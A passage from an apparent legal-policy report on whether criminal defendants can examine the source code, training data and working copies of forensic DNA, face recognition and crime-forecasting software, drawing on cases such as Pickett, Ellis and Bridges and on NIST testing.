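If a defendant can have only one of the two, a working copy of the program will usually be more useful than the code, especially if it shows the intermediate results for each locus. The defendant's expert can repeat the analysis, compare it with another program's, and check whether numbers that should agree do. If they don't, the case for seeing the code is much stronger, because the expert has a specific discrepancy to trace. But a judge who waits for a discrepancy before allowing any access to the code would miss faults like the one in *Chun*, which nobody had noticed without seeing the code.

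## What would training data show that source code does not?

The designers of a DNA program such as TrueAllele write the rules it follows, so an expert with enough time can compare the code with the published method. The programmers of a face recognition system instead write a general procedure for learning from examples, and the way the system compares faces depends on the photographs they supply. An expert could read all the code, find no errors, and still not know whether the system confuses people of one ethnic group more often than people of another.

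### The same code with different faces

Modern face recognition uses neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. The code sets the order of the calculations, and the model weights are the numbers the network multiplies by. The weights start out random. During training, the network compares faces, and a training program checks the answers against labels that identify the person in each picture, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. After many repetitions, the network can run without the training pictures, so a vendor can sell it without them.

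A much simpler program can show how the training examples change the result. Suppose it can use only ten of twenty yes-or-no features of a face, and reports a match when two photographs agree on all ten. In training, it picks the ten that vary most among the people it is shown, because a feature that nearly everyone has is little help in telling them apart. Half of group A and 90% of group B have each of the first ten features. For the other ten, the proportions are reversed. Each feature varies independently of the rest.

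Two strangers agree on an evenly split feature half the time. On a feature that 90% of their group have, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the programmers train the program only on group A, it picks the ten features that split group A evenly. If they train it on equal numbers from both groups, the two kinds of feature are equally useful, and it might pick five of each. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the program wrongly reports as matches:

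| Training set | False-match rate, group A | False-match rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 0.5^10 ≈ 0.1% | 0.82^10 ≈ 13.7% |
| Equal numbers of A and B | 0.5^5 × 0.82^5 ≈ 1.2% | 0.5^5 × 0.82^5 ≈ 1.2% |

In a search of a thousand strangers from group B, the first version would wrongly match about 137 people and the second about 12, even though their code is identical. The second version is worse for group A because the program can use only ten features. A real network can learn far more patterns, so improving accuracy for one group need not reduce it as much for the other.

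In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained a published network design on real faces five times with the same settings. One version was trained on 1.2 million pictures of 28,000 people, drawn about equally from African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian subsets. Each of the other four was trained on the same collection with one group left out. The version trained on all four groups had the highest average accuracy, 93.98%, but it was also trained on a third more pictures than the others, so balance may not be the only reason.

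The researchers then removed bands of coarse or fine detail from test photographs and measured how much the similarity scores changed. The networks relied on different bands for different ethnic groups, and the differences were larger in the more biased versions. An expert could find this by testing a working copy of each network, without the training pictures, but not by reading the code.

Balanced training data do not guarantee equal accuracy. Huber and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which balancing the numbers of men and women did not necessarily reduce the accuracy gap between them. Other researchers have traced gaps to hairstyles, make-up, facial hair and lighting. An expert can therefore use the composition of a training set to decide where to look for errors, but someone still has to run the program to count them.

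### What an expert could learn from the pictures

Derek Riley, a computer scientist at the Milwaukee School of Engineering, was the defence expert in Francisco Arteaga's robbery case. According to the summary of his declaration by Mawla, the appeals judge, Riley wanted to examine how the developers had designed and trained the software, because flaws there could bias its results. He also wanted to know how well it handled images like the one police had used, a still from a shop's surveillance video. Without this information, he thought, nobody could treat the search result as scientifically replicable.

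New Jersey's public defender relied on Riley's report in the later *Miles* case. Lerer (2025), in *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae*, writes that a system can accurately identify only photos similar to those it trained on. This is too strong, since developers build these systems to recognise people and conditions that were not in their training data. But a system trained on few blurred pictures taken from above may well do worse on such pictures.

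Riley called the training data critical, but they were not among the thirteen items that Arteaga's lawyer requested. The list included the source code and details of the database police had searched. The State could have produced everything on it without revealing whose faces the software was trained on. Miles's lawyer copied the list and so also left out the training data. Defence lawyers who want training data should ask for them by name, and under *Miles* they will probably have to show a particularized need if the data are proprietary.

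An expert with access to the training data would want to know how many people from each demographic group it contains and what kinds of photograph they appear in. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested a commercial system used in forensic work and seven open-source ones, mainly on computer-generated faces. Results hardly differed between groups on passport photographs. On simulated surveillance stills and video, the systems wrongly matched strangers from several groups, including South Asians, Southeast Asians and Afro-Caribbeans, at least twice as often as average, but almost never did so with Europeans. A vendor's training set could include many South Asian faces but very few from surveillance footage.

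The expert could also check the labels. If the people who assembled the set put one person's name on another's picture, the network learned to treat the two as one person. A few such mistakes among millions of pictures may do little harm, but if they are concentrated in one group, the system may become worse at telling members of that group apart.

The data can also show whether a published test was fair. A system may do unusually well on people whose pictures it trained on, so a test that includes them can overstate its accuracy on everyone else. Geradts left one open-source system out of a test because the people in the test also appeared in the system's training set, MS-Celeb-1M. Huber and colleagues chose two ready-made networks for their experiments partly because the networks' training set did not overlap with the test data. Both could check for overlap because the developers had said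 which collections they used. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial system whose training data is secret, so a defendant may be given a high accuracy figure and be unable to tell whether the test included people from the training data.

### When the labels are police records

Labels are a bigger problem in crime forecasting than in face recognition. Someone can usually establish who is in a photograph, but a police record shows only where somebody noticed and recorded a crime. Other crimes may have gone unrecorded.

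Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated the problem in *To Predict and Serve?*, a 2016 simulation for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They ran a forecasting method published by the founders of PredPol, then a leading vendor, on Oakland police records of drug crimes from 2010. They also estimated where people used drugs by combining a national survey with a model of the city's population. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but the police records were concentrated in a few mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods, and the method would have sent officers back to them. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would discover 20% more crime in the targeted places, the forecasts for those places rose further.

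The code was working as intended. An ordinary accuracy test might not have exposed the problem either, because testers would have compared the forecasts with later police records that had the same gaps. This makes the case for examining training data stronger in predictive policing than in face recognition, where testers can collect new photographs of known people and count the errors.

PredPol said its product did not forecast drug crimes. In 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler published a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared patrols guided by the algorithm with those guided by human analysts. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, and the trial could not have detected a bias that the analysts shared with the program. In 2021, Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga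 and Alexandra Chouldechova simulated forecasts based on victims' reports in Bogotá. They found that such reports can also bias forecasts, because victims report crimes less often in some districts than in others.

The trade-secret objection is weak here because the police compile the crime records themselves. A department can examine them without the vendor's permission, and Lum and Isaac did not need PredPol's help for their study.

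### The database and the settings

A face recognition system usually learns from different pictures than the ones police search. It might learn from photographs of film actors and then search a database of people who have been arrested. The training data affect how similar the system rates any two faces, and the search database limits whose faces it can return.

Lerer explains that the database matters so much because police systems generally return a fixed number of candidates, whether or not the person sought is in it. If an offender has never been arrested, a search of arrest photographs can return only innocent people. A larger database contains more lookalikes, and somebody with several pictures in it has more chances to appear. One of the searches in the *Miles* case returned five pictures of Miles himself, which information about the training data would not have revealed.

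The two searches that ranked Miles so differently also used different software, from the vendors NEC and Rank One. Different training could explain the gap, but the defence should check the search records first.

Settings can affect a test as well as a search. Geradts found that the commercial system failed to find a face in 22% of his images at its default minimum distance between the eyes, but in only 3.3% at a lower minimum. Most of the lost images showed small faces from surveillance footage, so a laboratory that used the default could discard most of the hardest cases and report a misleadingly low error rate. The New Jersey Supreme Court recorded a similar warning from the biometrics expert Michael King that investigators often relax or remove settings that support accuracy.

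A long candidate list also gives the person reviewing it more chances to accept a wrong match. Suppose a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each candidate, and all fifty on the list are wrong. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, according to a National Academy of Sciences calculation that Lerer cites.

Laboratories that convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio need another set of pictures to learn which scores are typical of the same person and which of different people. The single conversion Geradts used for all groups overstated the evidence for Indonesian faces and understated it for Northern European ones, with a more than fivefold gap between the two groups. Tests on two collections of real faces confirmed the bias, though its size varied considerably. The laboratory may itself hold the pictures used for conversion, in which case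 it cannot blame the vendor if they are not disclosed.

Experts in actual cases may therefore spend most of their time on other issues. *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King* (2024) lists four main concerns about a police search: the images, the algorithms, the size of the database and the weight that investigators gave to the lead.

### *Bridges*: what police must know about what they buy

A British case dealt with what police should do when their vendor will not describe its training data. South Wales Police used NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese company NEC, to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged its use on two days in 2017 and 2018. One of his arguments relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when they make decisions. Because the duty concerns process, Bridges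 did not have to prove the software was biased.

A lower court rejected the argument. It saw no specific reason to suspect bias and noted that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) reversed that ruling.

Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, said in evidence for Bridges that accuracy depends considerably on the training data. He said that checking for bias would require at least the numbers of men and women and of people of different races in the data. Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, replied that the precise make-up, scale and sources of the data were commercially sensitive. He said the set had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities from different regions of the world, but he gave no figures on ethnicity. Jain answered that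 this was not enough to rule out bias, and conceded that without the data he could not say whether the software discriminated.

Dominic Edgell, a police officer, reviewed 290 alerts and found that 208 were false. White north Europeans accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones, and he saw no sign of bias. But a false-match rate also depends on how many people in each group passed the camera without setting off an alert, and the police had deleted the images of those people almost immediately to protect privacy. About three of the false alerts involved people who were not white north Europeans, which would be a high rate if 100 such people had passed the camera but a low one if 10,000 had.

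Edgell's figures also showed that 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men. A number of the false alerts for women were matches to mainly two people on the watchlist, whose features were apparently so generic that they resembled many others. Explaining the difference would therefore require looking at the watchlist as well as the training data.

The judges ruled against the police because the force had never tried to find out, either directly or through independent verification, whether the software was biased. They accepted that there was no evidence that it was, and they did not choose between Jain and Roberts. NEC's wish for confidentiality "may be understandable", they wrote, but it did not enable the police to meet a duty that they could not delegate. Having an officer check the matches was not enough either, because people also misidentify faces. The court declared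 that the force had breached the equality duty. Bridges also won on two other grounds, privacy and data protection.

The ruling did not require NEC to disclose its training data. A police force could satisfy the judges by commissioning an independent test. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) has since tested an algorithm from another vendor, Idemia, for accuracy and demographic differences. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, read *Bridges* as a decision about whether the government or the person affected must test for discrimination. Placing that duty on the police helps people in Bridges's position, because the police cannot use a vendor's secrecy as an excuse for not knowing whether the software discriminates. But Bridges was not on trial, and the duty does not give a defendant a right to inspect anything.

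### Why data are harder to hand over than code

One objection that vendors can raise to disclosing training data, but not code, is the privacy of the people in the pictures. Geradts notes that the European Union treats biometric data used to identify somebody as a special category that needs a specific legal basis. Privacy is a strong argument against publishing a training set, but a weaker one against letting one expert examine it under a protective order, since the vendor has already copied and processed the same pictures for profit.

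A vendor may also have licensed the pictures on terms that forbid sharing them. Researchers face similar limits. Geradts published his code and plans to release his computer-generated faces, but he refers readers to the owners of the four collections of real faces. A licence that bars copying might still allow an expert to examine the pictures on the vendor's computers.

Some vendors may have had no right to use the pictures in their training sets. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models built from users' photographs without their proper consent. Such a vendor could lose its product if it revealed its training data, so it has a strong motive for secrecy. But its claim to the court's protection is weak, because trade-secret law protects the value of secret information, not a company's interest in avoiding a regulator.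 A protective order would at least postpone a conflict with the regulator, though the people in the pictures might never learn that their images were used.

The size of the collections is also an obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* says that developers themselves may find it difficult to control or even understand the demographics of such large collections. An expert who spent one second on each picture in Huber and colleagues' set of 1.2 million would need 333 hours, more than eight working weeks. For many purposes, though, a random sample is enough. A sample of 1,000 pictures would show a group's share to within about three percentage points, however large the collection, but it would be little use for finding out whether a particular person's picture is there.

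### When the vendor does not have the data

A company can sell a tool to the police without having trained the model inside it. In the *Miles* case, police used a shared facial recognition module that was run by a regional drug-enforcement programme and ran NEC and Rank One software, according to Frascella, Kunkler and colleagues in *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center*. The prosecutor deals with the police, but each developer knows what data its own software was trained on, so a court order addressed to the prosecutor may never reach the company that has this information.

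This had already happened in *Arteaga*. New Jersey detectives had asked the New York Police Department to run the search, so the prosecutors were one step further from the software. Lerer reports that when the case returned to the trial court, the prosecutors said they could not obtain the material the appeals court had ordered.

Products built on large language models make the problem worse. In 2024 Axon, which sells body cameras to police, launched Draft One, a program that uses an OpenAI model to draft police reports. Axon can describe its instructions to the model and how it tested the product, but it cannot hand over OpenAI's training data. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company assembled its training data. A defendant could subpoena OpenAI, but might learn very little from a vast collection of text about why the program got one sentence wrong. The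 camera's recording and the program's draft would be more useful.

A police department has more power than a defendant to deal with this, because it can refuse to buy the product. It could require the vendor to name every outside model in the product and to get certain facts about the training data from each model's maker.

### Smaller disclosures

A developer could describe its training data without releasing the pictures, which would expose people's faces. A summary could state where the developer got the examples, when it collected them, who labelled them, and which public tests overlap with them. The developer could give this summary to the vendor, which could pass it on to the police. *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues, 2020) recommends data transparency by vendors and third parties to help assess facial recognition systems in new settings.

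Composition statistics, such as those Jain wanted in *Bridges*, are more specific, but they depend on how the developer sorted people into groups. Huber and colleagues warn that the usual four ethnic categories probably oversimplify. Automated sorting may also be unreliable. Geradts abandoned a program that predicted people's groups from their photographs because it was only 54% accurate. A vendor that publishes percentages should therefore explain how it got them and let somebody check a sample.

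With search access, an expert could submit the photographs from an accuracy test and ask the vendor which of the people in them also appear in its training set. The expert would see only the matches or a count of them. Geradts used a similar method to check that his image generator had not reproduced real people, comparing 4,991 generated faces with 69,719 real photographs. A judge could protect privacy by limiting the searches to an agreed list, since otherwise someone could use them to find out whether a particular person was in the training set.

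None of these substitutes would let an expert retrain the system with one group left out, as Huber and colleagues did, or find mislabelled pictures that the vendor had missed. Few individual cases are likely to depend on either. In most face recognition cases, a working copy with the settings police used and a check for overlap between the training and test sets would probably help the defence more than the pictures themselves. A working copy is a poorer substitute in crime forecasting, where the records used to test the program may be as misleading as those used to train it.

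## Can the secret be shown to a few people under safeguards?

A judge who decides that a defendant needs a vendor's source code, or a working copy of its program, can keep the material from competitors by limiting who sees it. The judge can examine it in private, appoint a neutral expert, or let the defence's expert inspect it under a protective order. Some vendors also offer access voluntarily, on their own conditions. Any of these arrangements can preserve the trade secret, but some give the defence a much better chance of finding a fault than others.

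### A judge looking alone

In-camera review exposes a secret to the fewest people, and it works well when a judge can tell what matters by reading. In *Pennsylvania v. Ritchie* (1987), a man accused of abusing his daughter wanted to see a child-protection agency's file. The US Supreme Court had the trial judge read the file and give the defence anything important. The Court accepted that the man would lose the benefit of having his own lawyer read it.

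The Supreme Court rejected private screening by judges in *Alderman v. United States* (1969), a case about records of illegal electronic surveillance. The government wanted judges to pick out the relevant parts, but the justices thought the material was too extensive and complex for that, and that a judge might miss the importance of a remark that would mean a lot to the defendant. They said judges could instead order defendants and their lawyers to keep the records confidential.

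Software is more like the surveillance records than the agency's file. A judge who opened the code of New York's Forensic Statistical Tool could have read in a comment that the program dropped some data, but would have had to know the validation materials well to notice that they omitted this. The vendor could explain its code to the judge in private, but nobody would be there to contradict it. In-camera review is better suited to narrow questions, such as whether a document contains a trade secret.

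A court-appointed expert can make up for the judge's lack of training. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the expert must tell both sides the findings, and either side may question the expert. But the defence cannot check those findings against the code. The expert also answers the questions the judge thought to ask and, unlike a defence expert, has no client who will go to prison if an error goes unnoticed. Even careful neutral reviewers miss things, as those who examined the Alcotest's code in *Chun* did.

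European data protection law has a related procedure. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a credit-scoring case. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked, and the scoring company claimed trade secrecy.

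The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

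This takes the decision away from the company, and a data protection authority may have technical staff that a criminal court lacks. But the customer is still not present when someone else examines the secret. The ruling also does not apply directly to police, because it interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which excludes the work of authorities that investigate and prosecute crime. A separate EU directive for those authorities gives people a right to see their data. That right does not expressly include information about the logic of an automated decision, and governments may restrict access to protect investigations.

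### The dispute over terms in *Pickett*

A protective order lets the defence's own expert examine the secret material, which avoids the main weakness of in-camera review, but its value depends on the terms. In *Pickett*, everyone agreed that an order could protect TrueAllele's source code, but the argument on the defence's request was postponed at least seven times while the lawyers tried and failed to negotiate one.

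Cybergenetics first proposed a non-disclosure agreement, a private contract rather than a court order. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, the company would choose the time and place of the inspection, send a representative to supervise it and record it on video. The expert could take only handwritten notes and would have to give them to the company afterwards.

The State later accepted a court order in place of the contract, moved the inspection to the prosecutor's office, and dropped the demand for the notes, along with some large inspection fees. The two sides still disagreed about the penalty for a leak and the conditions of the inspection.

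The State wanted the defence to be automatically liable for $1,000,000 if it mishandled the material, even through carelessness. It also wanted the defence to accept the authority of Pennsylvania's courts and buy $3,000,000 of liability insurance. Nathaniel Adams, Pickett's expert, did not believe any expert would agree to automatic liability. A fixed penalty is useful because a vendor may find it hard to prove how much a leak cost, but an expert working on one case has little reason to take a risk of that size. The judges noted that a federal court in Northern California, which handles some of the country's most valuable patent disputes, has a model protective order with no financial penalty. They thought the ordinary punishments for disobeying a court, including prosecution for contempt, could deter leaks.

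The inspection terms would have limited what Adams could discover. He could not copy or photograph anything, and could not compile the code into a working program. Nor could he email a biologist or statistician about what he had found. Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, had estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through its 170,000 lines:

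170,000 lines ÷ 10 lines an hour = 17,000 hours, or 8.5 years of 2,000 working hours

Perlin offered this as a reason the code would be of little use to the defence, but the judges thought it showed that looking at the code with a pen and paper was not a meaningful review. At that speed, an expert would read 240 lines in three eight-hour days. The figure exaggerates the work a real review would take, since an expert with a search tool would concentrate on the parts that affected the case. But the State's terms would have made such selective reading difficult too.

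Pickett's lawyers proposed an order that would bar anyone with a commercial interest in a competing product from examining the code. The expert would work on a computer supplied by Cybergenetics, with no network connection, but could run necessary software and copy short passages of code into a report. The lawyers would file that report under seal. The table compares this proposal with the State's position and with the policies that two vendors have since published.

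| Term | State's offer in *Pickett* | Pickett's proposal | Policies of STRmix (2020) and Cybergenetics (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Prosecutor's office | Not specified | Office of the vendor's lawyers, unless the vendor chooses or agrees to another |
| Supervision | Required | Not specified | Vendor's representative stays in the room |
| Notes | By hand only | Notes, screenshots and short passages of code | By hand, or typed on a computer the vendor supplies |
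| Penalty for a leak | $1,000,000, automatically | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breaches | Left to a separate agreement |
| Cost | Inspection fees dropped | Not specified | Expert pays the vendor's full costs |

The Appellate Division found Pickett's protections reasonable and left the trial judge to settle the details. It also made the right of access conditional, so the State owes disclosure only if it chooses to use an expert who relies on the software. Prosecutors who have other evidence can therefore keep the code secret by giving up the TrueAllele result.

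### Access that did not work in *Ellis*

Even a broad disclosure order can leave experts unable to inspect a program properly. In *United States v. Ellis*, the first federal case to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code, the protective order also covered the outside software that the program depends on, its development records, and records of errors and unexpected results. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist who worked for the defence, says in *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (2022) that her team received two computers. One ran a finished copy of TrueAllele but did not show how it worked internally. The other held the source code, but the team could not build a working program from it.

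Some of the code files and many of the outside components were missing. Somebody had moved the files out of their folders into one large collection. The computer used an operating system on which the company did not normally build TrueAllele, and there were no build instructions. Matthews compares the first computer to a running car with its bonnet locked, and the second to a pile of car parts with some missing.

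This mattered because the team wanted to follow Ellis's data through the program. Programmers normally do that with a debugger, which runs a program one step at a time and shows which instructions it uses. One of the prosecution's experts agreed that nobody could tell from the material which functions had processed Ellis's data. The team could not even be certain that the finished program came from the code on the other computer, because a programmer can change code without changing the version number.

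Prosecutors replied that the defence could test individual functions, and that letting it build the whole system would put Cybergenetics at too much risk. Matthews says they never explained where the extra risk came from. The concern has some basis, because a complete working system would be worth more to a thief than the separate files. But if an expert cannot remove anything from a locked computer, the working system is no easier to steal than the files.

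Matthews was working for one side, and the company might describe the inspection differently. But Adams also failed to build a working copy of STRmix in *Caneiro*, and the judge partly blamed him for not asking for more help. A judge could prevent both problems by ordering the vendor to show, before the inspection, that the code on the review computer builds and reproduces the result in the case. An expert who then found nothing could not blame missing files.

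Matthews also points out that experts more often get access to source code to look for signs of copying, which is a completely different kind of review. An expert can find copied passages largely by comparing two texts, but checking whether a program works correctly requires running it, often with help from specialists in other fields.

### Inspection on the vendor's terms

Buckleton and colleagues, who develop STRmix, support supervised access to the code and argue that the useful debate is about practical conditions. They say that letting experts keep the code at their own desks, with no personal penalty for a leak, would be "completely ineffective protection". They cite the DNA Commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics, which doubts that source code helps a court establish facts but accepts supervised access with no copying. Buckleton helped write the Commission's recommendations.

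Under STRmix's policy, an expert signs the agreement at least a month in advance and normally travels to the office of the company's lawyers in Akron, Ohio. The code comes with a programming tool that lets the reader search it and move between related functions, which Matthews considers essential. The expert may also ask for test records and change requests. For some older versions, though, certain documents, such as reports tracking known issues, never existed, according to the policy.

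The policy also offers a working copy of the program for 60 days, for an installation fee of $150. This copy can display the intermediate steps of a calculation, which an expert would need to find the kind of fault that affected EuroForMix. Buckleton and colleagues write that giving the defence an executable allows "as much testing as is desired or could be afforded".

The policy lets the expert use only data from the case and settings that the crime laboratory has already established. The expert therefore cannot test how often the program gets mixtures of known DNA wrong, or how the result changes under different laboratory settings. A more recent licence for defence use from STRmix (2024) keeps these limits. It also lets the company end the licence at its sole discretion, and forbids the expert to share the results outside the defence team without permission.

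The developers have described the 60 days as renewable, and the 2020 policy allows an extension if both sides agree. Under the 2024 licence, an expert who wants more time has to buy the program.

STRmix's penalties are milder than those Pickett faced. A standard STRmix agreement (2021) covers the executable and manuals, but not the source code, and sets no fixed fine. If the expert breaks the terms, the company can seek an injunction and recover its legal costs.

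Since *Pickett*, Cybergenetics' disclosure terms have become more like those of its competitor, STRmix. Its *Access to TrueAllele Casework Software by Legal Teams* (2023) lets experts type their notes and use the program for 90 days. The policy does not limit testing to data from the case, although a separate licence also applies. Like STRmix, Cybergenetics makes every disclosure "subject to the sole discretion of the Company".

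That discretion is the main weakness of voluntary access, because a judge may treat the offer as a reason not to order disclosure. The press release *DC Court 'STRmix Declared Suitable for DNA Forensic Testing by FBI'* (2019) reports that a judge in Washington, DC, refused that year to make prosecutors produce STRmix's code, noting that the owners would show it to defence experts who asked. A defendant in this position gets access without a long legal argument but has less power to bargain over the terms.

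The judge would do better to treat the vendor's policy as an opening offer, putting its reasonable terms into a protective order and removing those that prevent useful testing, such as the restriction to case data. The judge could also cap the vendor's charges, since permission to inspect doesn't help a defendant who cannot pay for the inspection. Cen and colleagues point out that access to experts and computing power matters as much as access to a model or its documents.

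The order should also specify how an expert's findings may be used. An expert can usually describe a fault without reproducing the code around it, as EuroForMix's developer did. But Pickett's own proposal would have limited use of the material to his defence, so an expert who found a serious error might have been unable to warn other defendants. A judge could allow the expert to report a confirmed fault publicly after giving the vendor time to correct it. This would keep the code secret, though the report might harm the vendor's reputation.

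AN0M was an encrypted messaging app that the FBI and the Australian Federal Police used in a secret operation. In a High Court of Australia filing about prosecutions based on the app, the respondents wrote that the computer programming experts had no real dispute about how the platform worked. The disagreement was about whether the police had collected the messages lawfully. The court unanimously upheld the use of the evidence, according to the University of Queensland's *CPICL Director of Public Law, Associate Professor Rebecca Ananian-Welsh in the media* (2025). The experts' agreement is only weak support for controlled inspection, because experts can also reach agreement through documents and testimony. The secrecy in these cases also protected a police operation more than a product for sale.

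### What AI changes

Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years assumed a person reading without help. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described converting Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI model Claude. Bun is about three times as long as TrueAllele. The argument that a program is too long for a defence expert to review is no longer convincing.

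Vendors could also save work by using AI to assemble build instructions, gather the outside components and remove other customers' information from the records.

Finding a mistake in a program's statistics takes more than translating its code, however. An AI tool could compare TrueAllele's code with Perlin's published equations and list every difference, but many might be harmless, like most of the supposed errors that human reviewers reported in the Alcotest's code. An expert would still have to confirm that a suspected fault was real and affected the defendant's sample.

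The expert may not be allowed to use such a tool. The Texas Lawyers' Insurance Exchange's *Don’t Let AI Violate the Court’s Protective Order* (2026) warns that uploading protected documents to an AI tool may count as disclosing them to a third party. Under their access policies, STRmix and Cybergenetics both provide a note-taking computer with an internet connection. An expert who used that computer to type a passage of code into an online chatbot would probably break the agreement.

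Judges in civil cases have begun to set rules for this. A Kansas judge considered one such rule in December 2026, in a trademark dispute between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who was representing himself. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that Tillman had let OpenAI's Codex program read a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. The protective order required him to certify in writing beforehand that he could delete the information from the tool, keep unauthorised people out and use a secure environment. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his hard drive.

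The judge ruled that giving the program access to the files amounted to submitting them to it. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, but refused to ban AI from the whole case. Tillman had admitted that he could not vouch for the AI provider's storage and backup systems. A defence expert using an online tool would have the same problem.

Other judges have permitted AI under conditions. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court allowed confidential data into an AI tool only if a contract prevented the provider from training on it (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*). The court in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* went further and barred "open-loop" tools for all discovery material, while allowing secure, closed ones (Smith, 2026, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*). Both articles come from a company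 that sells legal document management software and has an interest in lawyers choosing closed tools.

An expert could avoid sending code to an outside provider by running an AI model on the review computer. Anyone can download some capable models and run them offline. The vendor would have to allow the installation, and somebody would have to pay for a powerful enough machine. Pickett's proposed order would have let the expert use necessary software, which could have included an AI model. If an order doesn't mention AI, the parties may later dispute whether the expert can use it.

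AI also makes executables riskier to share. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that had taken volunteers years. Buckleton and colleagues wrote in 2022, before that report, that it is safe to give the defence an executable. STRmix's licence forbids reverse-engineering the program, but that ban, like a ban on copying source code, relies on the user's honesty.

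DNA software may be harder to rebuild than a game. An AI tool can check a rebuilt game by comparing it with the original, but some DNA programs use random sampling, so their answers differ slightly each time. The rebuilt code would also lack the programmers' comments. Even so, vendors can no longer assume that withholding the source code keeps the method secret from everyone who has the program.

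Vendors may respond by keeping the program on their own computers and letting experts use it over the internet. Cybergenetics already offers cloud access to TrueAllele. Remote access makes the program much harder to reverse-engineer, but it may let the vendor see which tests the defence runs. A judge should therefore forbid the company to look at those tests or pass them to prosecutors.

The judge also has to compare this risk with the one the vendor already accepts. Dozens of crime laboratories have STRmix, and any of their employees could try to rebuild its code. One more copy, held by an expert under a court order, adds little risk. If a vendor gives working copies to its customers but says that giving one to the defence is too dangerous, the judge should ask why the defence expert is less trustworthy than those customers.

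### When the vendor or the State refuses

These safeguards work only if a judge can act when a vendor refuses to disclose. Judges usually exclude the evidence, as the trial judge did in *Chubbs* before the appeals court reversed the underlying disclosure order. Exclusion protects the defendant from a result that nobody could check, and it requires no power over the vendor. It achieves little when prosecutors never meant to use the result at trial, as in *Miles*.

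A judge can also dismiss the charges. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), a case about a secret informant, the US Supreme Court accepted that a judge may end the prosecution if the government withholds information the court has ordered it to disclose. Dismissal makes sense when the defendant cannot have a fair trial without the material and excluding one piece of evidence would not solve the problem. But it may free a guilty person because of a decision by a company outside the case.

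In *United States v. Michaud*, a federal prosecution in Washington State, excluding evidence led to the same outcome. The FBI had used hacking software to identify visitors to a child-abuse website. In 2016 the judge accepted that the defence needed the complete code and that the government had good reason to keep it secret. He did not force the FBI to disclose it, but he excluded the evidence the software had produced. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year to keep the code secret, and the defendant never learned whether the software had worked properly.

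If a vendor ignores a valid subpoena, a judge can hold it in contempt and fine it until it complies. This puts the pressure on the vendor, which is fairer to prosecutors who have honestly tried to get the material, and it leaves the evidence available if the vendor gives in. However, a state court usually needs help from a court in the vendor's home state to enforce a subpoena there, and a company may prefer a modest fine to revealing a valuable secret. In federal courts, a company that is not a party to the case generally has to be held in contempt before it can appeal an order to produce documents, so a vendor may refuse because it wants to appeal.

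Police and prosecutors can avoid much of this when they buy the software. The contract could require the vendor to provide a working review copy under a protective order, at a fixed price, whenever a court asks for one. The State would then have a right to the material and could no longer tell the judge that the vendor had refused its request.

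## Can independent testing or audit replace disclosure?

Even under a protective order, the vendor has to show its code to an expert working for the other side, and to another expert in the next case. Instead, one neutral body could test the tool and publish its error rates without revealing the vendor's methods. Defendants who cannot afford an expert could use the results too. Face recognition developers already submit their software to a test of this kind.

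### How NIST tests face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on two main tasks. In a one-to-one test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In a one-to-many test, it searches for a face in a gallery of known people, as the police do.

Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), developers send executables, not source code. NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business information, to use it only for the test, and not to share it without permission. It publishes the results under the developer's name.

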